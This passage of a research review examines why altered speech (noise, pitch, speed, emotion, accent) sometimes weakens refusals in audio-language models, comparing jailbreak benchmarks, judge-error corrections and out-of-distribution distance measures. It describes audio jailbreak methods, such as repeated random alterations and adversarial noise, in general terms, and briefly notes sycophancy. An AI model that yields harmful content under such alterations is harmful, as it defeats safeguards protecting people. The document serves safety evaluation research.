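The 18 models tested had difficulty declining unanswerable questions while still answering answerable ones. On ambiguous yes-or-no questions, where declining was correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.75 out of 100 and OpenAI's older o1 scored 57.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.25 on answerable yes-or-no questions with a misleading premise, but only 21.75 when such questions were open-ended. Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse improved its performance on unanswerable questions but worsened it on answerable ones. Fine-tuning similarly raised the quality of Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 14.5 to 27.0 but lowered its score on a general test from 64.2 to 59.0.

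Zhu and colleagues' selection of questions may favour some models. They kept a generated question only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all agreed on whether it had an answer, and then tested those same three models. Among the closed models, o1 did best overall on the unanswerable questions, but questions on which it disagreed with either GPT-4o or o3 had already been removed.

*MMOOC* covers only images, but tests with harmful spoken requests need a similar distinction. If a test records only whether the reply was harmful, "I couldn't make out what you said" and "I can't help with that" both count as harmless.

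### Speech tests with harmless questions

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) applies the corruption design to speech recognisers and scores them by transcription errors. Tests of audio-language models also have to score the model's answer.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCB Bench*, tested conversation in Chinese with recordings of real people. Their robustness tests contain 1,415 recordings and cover three sources of variation:

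- the speaker, including age, accent, volume and speed
- the environment, including echo, outdoor noise, television, music and a broken signal
- the content, including mispronunciations, grammatical errors and sudden changes of topic

Each varied recording has an ordinary one for comparison. Where possible, the same person read the same request again under the new condition, which kept the voice constant. Age is an exception because a child's or an elderly person's recording needs a different speaker. For volume, speed and broken signals, the researchers processed existing recordings. Changes of content alter the words, so only the first two groups of changes resemble altered audio.

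Echo, fast speech and elderly voices caused the largest losses for most of the nine models. Step-Audio 2 mini scored 38 on recordings with echo, half its score on the ordinary versions. Grammatical errors and mispronunciations usually did less harm. Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat lost the least overall. The models replied in speech, which a recogniser transcribed before GPT-4o scored the quality of the answers. Some of the loss could therefore come from unclear spoken replies rather than poor understanding of the input.

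Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, gave 22 models 2,300 factual questions in synthetic speech, then repeated them with hesitations, repetitions, interruptions and background sound. Their measure is relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on changed speech / accuracy on normal speech

A value of 1 means no loss of accuracy. Scoring each model relative to its own accuracy on normal speech makes weak and strong models comparable, but it can also be misleading. Kimi-Audio averaged 0.98 across the conditions and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 0.88, so Kimi-Audio looks more robust. However, Kimi-Audio answered 45.5% of the questions correctly on normal speech and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 60.7%. Across the conditions, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking still averaged about 53%, against about 45% for Kimi-Audio.

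People also rated a tenth of the changed recordings for whether the meaning was still clear. The average rating was 0.97 out of 1, and the lowest was 0.94, for white noise. GPT-4o-audio, an older OpenAI model, had a relative accuracy of 0.96 with background music and 0.97 with other people talking, but only 0.20 with white noise. Listeners could still follow the questions, so the noise had not destroyed the words. The score doesn't show whether the model misheard the questions, declined to answer or gave wrong answers.

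Liu and colleagues then varied the severity and compared two cascaded systems. Both used GPT-4o to answer, but one transcribed the speech with Whisper and the other with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks. The table gives their relative accuracy under white noise.

| Recogniser | Mild noise | Medium noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
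| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The noise was identical for both systems, so the difference came from the recognisers. Whisper's much broader training is a likely reason, although the two also differ in design. The severity of the noise is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a recording is to a particular model.

### Safety tests on altered speech

Safety tests use the same method with harmful requests and measure the rate of harmful responses instead of accuracy. Testers also need to check that the altered requests are still intelligible.

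In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (ACL 2026) tested seven models on AJailBench, a benchmark of 1,495 spoken prompts in ten categories of harm, along with altered versions. To check that an alteration preserved the meaning, they transcribed the altered recording with a speech recogniser and used a language model to score how closely the transcript matched the original text. They kept only alterations that reached a minimum score, which human annotators helped to set.

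This check makes the results easier to interpret, and earlier studies often lacked one. But the tested model may still have misrecognised speech that the recogniser could transcribe. The check could also bias a test of the OOD hypothesis, because it removes recordings that a person can follow but the recogniser can't transcribe, and these may be among the most unfamiliar in the collection. Human listeners, like those in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, would avoid this problem but cost more. Ideally, a test of refusal would also ask the model to repeat or explain harmless requests with the same alterations.

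The wording of the prompts matters too. Song and colleagues started from written prompts that use tricks to get round refusals, and kept those that had worked on older versions of ChatGPT, so a harmful answer to an altered recording could be due to the trick, the sound or both. To isolate the effect of the sound, researchers have to compare each altered recording with the unaltered version of the same prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did with plainly worded requests in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*. Even then, the result applies only to prompts of that kind, because altering the sound might make little difference to a prompt that already works and more to a plain request that the model would otherwise refuse.

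### Unknown training data and synthetic voices

When Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, they knew what data most classifiers had been trained on. Today's models are trained on huge, often undisclosed collections, and Zhang and colleagues warn that general robustness tests may contain material a model has already seen, a problem known as data leakage.

Leakage from training data can distort an altered-speech test in two ways. A model that was trained on the test questions may answer them from memory even when it hears only part of the recording, which would make its drop in accuracy misleadingly small. The altered recordings may also not be OOD at all if the training data included the same alteration. This is a real possibility because developers of speech systems commonly add noise, music, echo and changes of speed to their training recordings.

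Benchmarks can also change what later models train on. Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers train vision-language models on resampled, distorted, flipped and blurred images. This would probably improve a model's score on their benchmark, but the model might still fail on a distortion that its training didn't include. To measure how well a model handles unfamiliar input, researchers need some kinds of alteration to be kept out of its training, and they can't check this for a closed model. A closed model's high effective robustness may therefore come from a general ability to handle change or from training on the same alterations used in the test.

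A drop in accuracy could mean that the input was unfamiliar or that it no longer contained enough information. Severe noise, for example, can mask a word so completely that no listener could recover it, and training on more noise would not help. The human ratings in *VOCALBENCH-DF* help to separate the two explanations, but most tests don't also measure how far the inputs are from the training data.

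The unaltered recordings can be a problem too. AJailBench and *VOCALBENCH-DF* both use synthetic speech for theirs. Hu and colleagues object that synthetic speech poorly reflects the variety of real voices and surroundings, and that questions written for text benchmarks are longer and more formal than conversation. Synthetic speech is cheap to produce and lets researchers change one property at a time. Song and colleagues added variety by using 118 voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents, but their synthesiser spelled out some garbled words in the prompts letter by letter, which a person would be unlikely to do.

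Using synthetic speech as the baseline can bias the measured drop in performance in either direction. If the synthetic speech is unusually clear, models will do better on it than on real speech, and the measured drop will be larger than users would experience. If it is unfamiliar to the model, some failures will already appear in the baseline, and the measured drop will be too small.

Using synthetic speech as the baseline can lower accuracy before anything is altered. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 64.4% of the questions correctly from the original text and 60.7% from Whisper's transcripts of the normal synthetic recordings. That loss of almost four points reflects errors by both the synthesiser and the recogniser, and separating them would require a comparison with human recordings of the same questions.

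### Errors by automatic judges

The answers are usually graded by language models, which also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared their automatic judges with people on 2,000 responses. The judges agreed with people 96.8% of the time on whether a model had refused and 89.3% on the quality of its reasoning.

High agreement is less reassuring when harmful answers are rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 98% of the time but finds none of the harmful answers. Researchers therefore need two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers the judge calls harmful, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful answers it calls harmless.

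The observed harmful-response rate combines the harmful answers that the judge catches with the harmless ones that it mislabels:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

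Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, used this correction in October. They added noise designed to defeat refusals to 520 spoken harmful requests and played them to Qwen2-Audio, the 2024 model. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, called 76.7% of the answers harmful. One of the researchers then labelled 120 of these answers without knowing which condition they came from. The judge had called 2 of the 21 harmless answers harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.095, and had missed 13 of the 99 harmful ones, a false-negative rate of 0.131. The corrected rate is:

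(0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) = 0.672 / 0.774 ≈ 0.87

The judge had therefore understated the rate by about ten percentage points. The correction is uncertain, mainly because the false-positive rate is based on only 21 answers and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.027 to 0.289. Chen and colleagues give a range of about 0.83 to 0.95 for the corrected rate, which matches the formula's results when both error rates are at the low ends of their ranges or both are at the high ends. If one were high and the other low, the corrected rate could be as low as 0.76 or as high as 0.97, though this is less likely. The labels also came from a single person and may contain mistakes.

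The same error rates can't be assumed for other conditions. When Chen and colleagues removed one band of frequencies from the added noise, the judge labeled about 5% of the answers harmful. Applying the correction would give a true rate below zero, so the judge must have made fewer false positives in that condition, perhaps because the answers were clearer refusals. The researchers therefore left the other conditions uncorrected.

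Differences in judge error can make a model seem more vulnerable to altered speech when it isn't. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of both unaltered and altered requests, and the judge correctly flags 87% of those answers. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers to unaltered requests, the observed rate is 2.7%. If altered audio leads to more rambling answers and the judge wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones, the observed rate is 9.6%. The model would seem more than three times as vulnerable to altered speech, although its true rate of harmful answers had not changed.

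To rule this out, researchers need human labels from both the altered and unaltered conditions, and many of them when harmful answers are rare. Even a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless answers could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. That is higher than the harmful-response rate Cheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-Audio on openly harmful requests, whether unaltered or with a single alteration.

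## Do models fail more often as the audio is altered more?

Tests don't show that models generally give more harmful answers as the audio is altered more. If unfamiliar sound weakens refusals, they should, at least until they can't make out the words. A single alteration usually changes the harmful-response rate by a few percentage points, and whether the rate rises or falls depends on the model. The tests that varied the strength of the alteration used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but how they change with strength is still relevant to the hypothesis.

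### Single alterations at increasing strength

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues had a synthetic voice read 159 harmful requests, then altered one property of the audio at a time, by amounts ranging from slight to extreme. Across all the models and settings, the largest rise in the harmful-response rate was about five percentage points, or eight of the 159 requests. Part of that rise is probably due to chance, because it is the largest of many results.

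Speed had the clearest effect. In every model, the rate fell close to zero once speech was more than about three times normal speed, probably because the words became hard to understand. At lower speeds, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DiVA were slightly more vulnerable to moderately fast speech, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to slow speech.

The failure rate showed no strong trend with volume, even though volume ranged from a hundredth to a hundred times the original. It showed none with pitch either, apart from isolated spikes, mostly in DiVA, and reverberation made little difference in rooms of any size. With background noise or music, models failed most often when the speech was still louder than the background. A second voice in the background rarely raised the failure rate, which the researchers attributed to the extra voice confusing the request. The trends for background sound combine results from plain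 requests and from written jailbreak prompts read aloud.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that training covered single alterations well. This is plausible for mild changes but less so for extreme ones, since few training recordings can contain a voice amplified a hundredfold or almost buried under music. Yet the failure rate didn't rise at those extremes. The acoustic version of the hypothesis can still explain this if the models could no longer recognize the words. But at lower strengths, where the words were still clear, single alterations raised the failure rate only slightly, if at all.

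The researchers also varied the strength of their main method, which alters several properties at once, by changing the spread of the bell-shaped distribution from which they drew the settings. A wider spread makes the average alteration stronger. With up to 480 tries per request on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a moderate spread got harmful answers to more requests than either a smaller or a larger one. This resembles the rise and fall that Zhou and colleagues found with shuffled images.

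However, a wider spread also makes the alterations more varied. With a very small spread, the 480 copies of a request sound nearly alike, so the attacker gets fewer distinct chances. When the researchers repeated one fixed alteration, the rate still rose with more tries, but much more slowly. The weak result for a small spread could therefore come from a lack of variety. To isolate the effect of strength, an experiment would have to make the alterations stronger on average while keeping them equally varied.

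Another analysis by Hughes and colleagues bears more directly on strength because it includes failures as well as successes. They collected 1,804 altered recordings, half of which had produced a harmful answer to each request and half of which had not. They then trained a random forest classifier to predict which recordings had produced a harmful answer, using the six settings of the alteration and an encoding of the original recording. It scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the encoding it scored 0.68, so the settings do contain some information about success, but not much. A random forest can learn a rise followed by a fall as easily as a steady trend, so a strong effect of either shape should have produced a higher score. However, the randomness of the models' answers limits how high any such score could go and may hide part of the effect.

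### The same edits in nine models

Cheng and colleagues applied 20 edits to spoken versions of 2,497 explicit questions, which are openly harmful, and 2,203 implicit ones, where the harm is less obvious. They tested nine models. To save money, they gave GPT-4o-Audio only 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions. The table shows each model's harmful-response rate on unaltered explicit questions and the change in that rate, in percentage points, under four of the edits.

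| Model | Unaltered | Machine noise | Smaller rise in pitch | Larger rise in pitch | Faster speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.7 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −5.5 | −5.6 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −6.1 | −5.1 | −3.2 | +1.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +20.3 | +3.6 | +8.8 | +14.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +28.6 | +17.6 | +24.1 | −22.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | +4.4 | −0.5 |
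| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | −1.1 | −0.3 | +7.9 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The same machine noise nearly doubled SALMONN-13B's failure rate, to 59.9%, lowered Qwen2-Audio's by about a third and left GPT-4o-Audio's unchanged. Faster speech changed the rates of the two sizes of SALMONN in opposite directions. The smaller model's result is odd because its rate on implicit questions fell by 4.2 points under the same edit. Changes on implicit questions were mostly smaller, with machine noise raising SALMONN-13B's rate by 9.2 points.

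Cheng and colleagues tested some edits at several strengths. The larger rise in pitch gave a higher failure rate than the smaller one in seven of the nine models, although the difference in GPT-4o-Audio was a single question. The larger drop in pitch gave the higher rate in only four models. They also amplified the first second of each recording by three amounts. SALMONN-7B's rate rose by 14.4, 21.3 and 21.4 points, so most of the effect was already present at the mildest level. No level of amplification changed the rate by more than five points in the seven models other than SALMONN. More alteration therefore does more harm for some pairs of model and edit, but the other pairs show little effect or the opposite one.

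A model's rate of harmful answers may fall because it no longer understands the questions, not because it has become safer. Under the larger rise in pitch, SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to only about 0.5% of the explicit questions, and Cheng and colleagues count it among the resilient models. But Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, found that SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to text much more often than to speech, and attributed the gap to its poor performance on audio. Poor comprehension may also explain its low rate on the pitch-raised questions.

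The changes in GPT-4o-Audio's results are too small to interpret. The largest rise, 1.5 points, was four questions out of 262. Cheng and colleagues asked three volunteers to judge the answers to the unaltered recordings. The volunteers counted three, five and six harmful answers from GPT-4o-Audio, while the automatic judge had counted two, so changing the judge affected the count about as much as any of the edits did.

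The strength of the noise is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues give a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB, which by the usual definition means the noise had a thousand times the power of the speech. SALMONN-13B answered most of the questions, which it could hardly have done with noise that loud. They may have meant that the noise was 30 dB weaker than the speech, which would be faint. If so, a barely noticeable change produced the largest rise in the benchmark.

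### Could differences in training explain the disagreement?

The out-of-distribution hypothesis can explain why models disagree, since an alteration might be present in one model's training recordings and absent from another's. There is evidence that noise in the training data matters for recognition. The *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) observes that heavy background noise can make recognisers built on language models produce long, repetitive text that nobody spoke. It reports that including a substantial amount of real noisy speech in training made its recogniser more robust and largely solved the problem. Training an audio-language model the same way might well make it respond to a noisy request as it would to a clean one.

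Encoder training is unlikely to fully explain why SALMONN and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio models respond differently to noise. Hughes and colleagues note that both build on the Whisper encoder, so much of what their encoders learned came from the same audio. Their developers trained them differently afterwards, and the difference could have arisen at any later stage.

The two models also differ in ways unrelated to sound. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (October 2025) included a test with typed requests, in which SALMONN-13B gave unsafe answers to 48.5% of the requests and Qwen2-Audio to 2.3%. SALMONN's refusals were therefore weak even without altered audio, and weak refusals may be easier to disrupt. But this can't be the full explanation either, because BLSP had the highest rate of all on unaltered questions and machine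 noise hardly affected it. Cheng and colleagues point instead to the models' internal layers, where the representations of altered recordings stayed apart from those of the originals in SALMONN-7B but converged with them in Qwen2-Audio.

Testing any of these explanations properly requires knowing which alterations each model was trained on at each stage. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio differ in backbone, data and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with machine noise in its data and one without, and compare how often each refuses noisy requests. If both refused equally often, unfamiliarity with noise would not explain SALMONN's failures.

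### Emotions, accents and voices

Anger, fear and regional accents are part of ordinary speech, so any failures they cause are harder to explain with the acoustic version of the hypothesis. The October 2025 study tested ten models on 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at low, medium and high intensity. The recordings were synthetic. The researchers remade an emotional recording unless at least three trained annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity.

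The least safe tone of voice differed by model. Anger raised MiniCPM-o-2.6's unsafe rate from 3.3% in a neutral voice to 8.0%. SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate was highest in a neutral voice, at 34.2%, and lowest in a fearful one, at 21.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate ranged from 2.8% to 4.8%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's stayed below 0.4%.

To study intensity, the researchers took the emotion that had produced the most unsafe answers from each model. They conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous. In their results, five of the ten models did have their highest rate at medium intensity, but two had it at high intensity and two at low, and one had the same rate at all three. Some of the peaks are also slight. Qwen2-Audio gave 12 unsafe answers at low intensity, 18 at medium and 13 at high, out of 520 requests each time. The larger effects go in other directions:

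| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, anger | 3.5% | 3.7% | 16.9% |
| SALMONN 13B, disgust | 88.1% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgust | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% |

The study doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that it may be either a bias in the training data or safety training that isn't robust enough.

A control experiment in *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that an authoritative tone had little effect when requests were worded plainly. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of these requests as text and 6% as speech, whether the voice was ordinary or authoritative. The rate stayed below 10% for every model in the experiment.

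Accent and voice barely affect the average rate of harmful responses across many models. Peng and colleagues tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests read by a standard American synthetic voice, then changed the speaker's gender, the accent or the speech synthesiser. They also recorded six human speakers. The average rate was 22.1% with the standard voice and between 21.5% and 24.5% in all the other conditions. The human recordings were at the bottom of that range, which is some evidence that results from synthetic speech carry over to real voices.

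Some models' rates changed much more than the average, however. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% to about 40% with British, Indian and Australian accents. SALMONN's rate halved with a British accent, from 38.6% to 19.1%, and hardly changed with an Indian one. Peng and colleagues suggest that accents other than American raise the rate because they are rare in the training data, but they didn't measure how rare. Their explanation also doesn't fit the British accent, which didn't change the average.

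Taken literally, the acoustic version can't explain a failure caused by an ordinary accent or an angry voice, because Whisper's training data included a wide variety of speakers. Its defenders could reply that natural speech can still be rare in a training set. Recognition errors give this reply some support, since Whisper's broad training evidently didn't prepare it equally well for every accent. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 11.0% across the whole collection. Half of the errors on Indian-accented speech were words that Whisper had added.

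The refusal rate of SALMONN, which has a Whisper encoder, changed by almost 20 points with a British accent but by less than three with an Indian one, which was among the hardest accents for all nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested. Narrow training should produce the opposite pattern, with refusals changing most for the accents that are hardest to recognise. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different recordings and systems.

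Natural voices are less of a problem for the refusal-coverage version, because models that learned to refuse from typed requests had no training on angry voices. But gaps in safety training should make a model less safe, and several of these changes made models safer. The refusal-coverage version can explain why fear lowered SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate only if the model also understood frightened speech less well.

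Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of change in ten open models. Direct spoken requests got harmful answers 7.1% of the time. For altered speech, the researchers counted a request as answered if any of 20 versions worked. The rate was 22.3% for versions made by signal processing, such as changes of pitch or added noise, and 45.8% for versions that differed in the way a person might speak. At face value, the rate for natural variation was about twice that for artificial distortion, the opposite of what the acoustic version would lead us to expect. But the natural versions also included other languages, and Peng and colleagues found that changing the language affects the rate far more than changing the accent. A test in one language would be needed to tell how much of the difference came from the voices.

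In tests with one try per request, leading models now fail less often. *VoxSafeBench* found similar refusal rates for speech and text in tests that included varied speakers and background sounds as well as clean speech.

### Does recognition weaken along with refusal?

The acoustic version of this explanation predicts that when altered audio weakens a model's refusals, it should also make the model worse at understanding the words. Recent studies of speech recognition show how much noise and fast speech reduce word recognition, apart from any effect on refusals.

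Moderate noise does little harm to speech recognition. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, noise as strong as the speech raised the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 4.7% to 7.4% and that of Whisper large-v3 from 7.8% to 12.1%. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) likewise found that noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB had little effect on overall error rates. Recognition gets much worse when the noise is stronger than the speech. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports an error rate that stayed below 7% as the ratio fell to 5 dB, then reached 26% at −5 dB and 50% at −10 dB. Language models that answered questions from these transcripts kept about 96% of their normal score at 5 dB and 67% at −10 dB.

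The kind of error also matters. *REMORA* (2026) tested a voice assistant's recogniser and found that noise mostly led to wrong words instead of missing ones. A wrong word could prevent a refusal by hiding the harmful part of a request from the model, but the answer would then probably be about something else. Mild reverberation hurt this recogniser as much as substantial noise did, but reverberation barely affected Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whose error rate rose only to 5.0% in the most reverberant condition. Even for recognition, then, there is no fixed ranking of alterations by severity.

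Speeding up speech can impair recognition more than adding noise. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded discussions of research papers and tested three recognisers on the original recordings, on versions played at 1.5 times the speed, and on versions with added white noise. The table gives the recognisers' word error rates for the Australian speaker.

| Recogniser | Normal | Faster | With noise |
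|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2% | 26.0% | 22.5% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 25.6% | 10.9% |

The dataset has only one speaker per accent, and the strength of its noise is unclear. Jin and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, but CrisperWhisper's low error rate is hard to reconcile with the 50% error rate at that ratio in the Korean study. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested four open audio-language models and found that they generally performed better with speed changes than with noise. Its speed changes were much smaller, at 20% in either direction, which may explain the difference.

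Compared with the results of Cheng and colleagues, these figures suggest that recognition and refusal don't weaken together. Speeding speech up by half made recognition much worse in *PAREDA*, but the same change moved the harmful-response rate by less than three points in seven of the nine audio-language models. Machine noise raised the rate by more than 20 points in both sizes of SALMONN, although recognisers usually work well in moderate noise. This counts against the acoustic version and fits a failure after the model has recognised the words. The evidence is indirect because the recognisers in these studies are mostly newer than SALMONN and may recognise speech much better.

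The two sets of results clearly agree only when the alteration is extreme. Hughes and colleagues found that harmful answers were most common when background noise was quieter than the speech, a level at which recognition is nearly intact, and almost absent when the speech was too fast to follow. Lost words can explain why harmful answers nearly disappear at the extremes, but not why they sometimes become more common under milder alteration.

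Noise and speaking rate also have no consistent effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) varied the volume of café and forest noise and found no stable trend across models and datasets. Speaking rate had a modest effect, with many exceptions. The paper tested only three volumes of each noise, too few to rule out that sycophancy rises and then falls in a particular model as the noise gets louder.

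## Does the audio that breaks a model lie further from its training data?

Published tests don't show that the audio that breaks a model lies further from its training data. The most direct test, by Hughes and colleagues in December 2024, passed recordings through a speech recogniser's encoder and found no difference between those that got harmful answers and those that didn't. But the test was weak, and it didn't measure distance from any training data. A later comparison of three models suggests that altered audio can produce distinctive vectors in the encoder without weakening refusals.

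### Measuring distance

Researchers usually measure distance between vectors instead of between waveforms. They run a new recording and a set of reference recordings through a model, take the vectors at one layer, and calculate how far the new recording's vector, z, lies from the reference vectors.

Nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumption about how the reference vectors are spread out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every vector to length 1 and takes the distance from z to the k-th closest reference vector:

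r_k = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

An input counts as OOD if r_k exceeds a chosen threshold. Setting k above 1 prevents one stray reference recording from making an unusual input seem familiar. *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applied the method to sound, including speech.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much the reference data varies in each direction. If μ is the average reference vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, then

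d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose each vector has two unrelated numbers with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in straight-line distance. For (2, 0), d² = 2²/4 = 1, so d = 1. For (0, 2), d² = 2²/0.25 = 16, so d = 4. If the first number measured background noise and the second measured pitch, the recording at (2, 0) would be ordinary and the one at (0, 2) very unusual.

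A generative model learns to produce data like its training data, and the likelihood it assigns to an input is another measure. A low likelihood suggests that the input is unlike the training data. For text, researchers often use perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the words.

Researchers judge a measure by how well it ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. They usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

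In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared the measures on two text models. The table gives the average AUC for detecting several kinds of unfamiliar text, using the models' output.

| Measure | News summaries | English–French translation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Perplexity can even be lower for unfamiliar text than for familiar text. The summarising model was trained on BBC articles, and perplexity scored 0.42 at detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which means it was lower for those articles than for BBC ones more often than not. One possible reason is that such models often respond to CNN articles with a stock sentence about image copyright, which is easy to predict.

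Likelihood has also done poorly on speech. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used the likelihood from a speech synthesiser to detect mispronounced sounds and reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.67, depending on the version of the score.

### How the layer and the reference data change the answer

The same recording can be near the reference data at one layer of a model and far from it at another. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Das, Vadi and colleagues (2023) trained wav2vec 2.0 to tell four British dialects apart, then tried to detect Indian, American, Nigerian and Australian English as unfamiliar. The standard Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.78. Combining the distances from all 12 layers and passing them to a nearest-neighbour detector raised the AUC to 0.96.

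The higher figure may overstate how well the detector distinguishes dialects. The British recordings came from one collection and the others from different ones, so the detector could have been responding to differences in microphones or rooms instead. In a second test, the familiar and unfamiliar dialects of Spanish all came from the same collection, and the same method reached only 0.80.

How closely distance tracks intelligibility also depends on the model. In *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations*, Behringer and Brendel (2026) took speech that was noisy, compressed or cleaned up by software, and measured how far its vectors lay from those of a reference version of the same recording. They compared these distances with the share of words that listeners understood. With a small version of Whisper, the correlation was −0.56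 for English and −0.58 for Mandarin, so listeners tended to understand fewer words as the distance grew. With wav2vec 2.0 before any training on transcripts, the correlation was almost zero in both languages. Within Whisper, the best layer for English was the last in the decoder, the part that writes the transcript, while the best for Mandarin was the last in the encoder.

An encoder produces many vectors for each recording, and researchers often average them before measuring distance. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can hide what makes a recording unusual. Suppose that every familiar recording has one vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar recording has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of recording average to about (0, 0), so they can't be told apart by any distance between their averages.

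Averaging can lose a lot of information. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors also accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. A method that learns which vectors to weight most heavily accepted only 13% of them. In audio, averaging would dilute any alteration that affects just part of a recording, such as the louder first second that Cheng and colleagues tested.

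The choice of reference data can reverse a result. If the variances in the two-number example were 0.25 and 4 instead of 4 and 0.25, the noisy recording would be four standard deviations from the mean and the one with unusual pitch only one. Hofmann and colleagues write that OOD detection is difficult for large language models because training in several stages makes it ambiguous which data is the reference, and because it is hard to find anything that such broad data leaves out.

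OOD detection is much easier for a model with a narrow task. Hofmann and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise seven kinds of machine by their sound, then tested it on eight other kinds. Their method detected the unfamiliar machines with an AUC of 0.93. The model had been trained only on the first seven kinds, so the other eight were clearly new to it.

### Comparing recordings that succeeded and failed

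Hughes and colleagues took the 1,804 recordings for their classifier test, half of them successful, from an experiment that applied the same 480 alterations to all 159 harmful requests. They also ran these recordings through a Whisper encoder, reduced the results to three dimensions with UMAP and grouped them into two clusters with k-means. The clusters didn't correspond to success and failure at all, and plots of all 480 versions of individual requests showed no separation either.

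If the successful recordings had been far less familiar to Whisper than the others, some separation would have been likely, so this is mild evidence against a strong form of the acoustic version. It can't rule out a weaker form, because all 1,804 recordings were altered and there was no normal speech to compare them with. Alteration could have pushed both groups equally far from the training data, while some other factor determined which recordings succeeded.

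The method could also have missed a real difference. With two clusters, k-means tends to find the largest division in the data, which might be between quiet and noisy recordings or between long and short requests. A difference linked to refusal could be much smaller. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) examines a different failure, in which Whisper outputs fluent sentences for audio that contains no speech. It reports that most of the information in Whisper's encoder about when this happens is in a small subset of features. A three-dimensional map of the whole representation could easily lose a signal like this.

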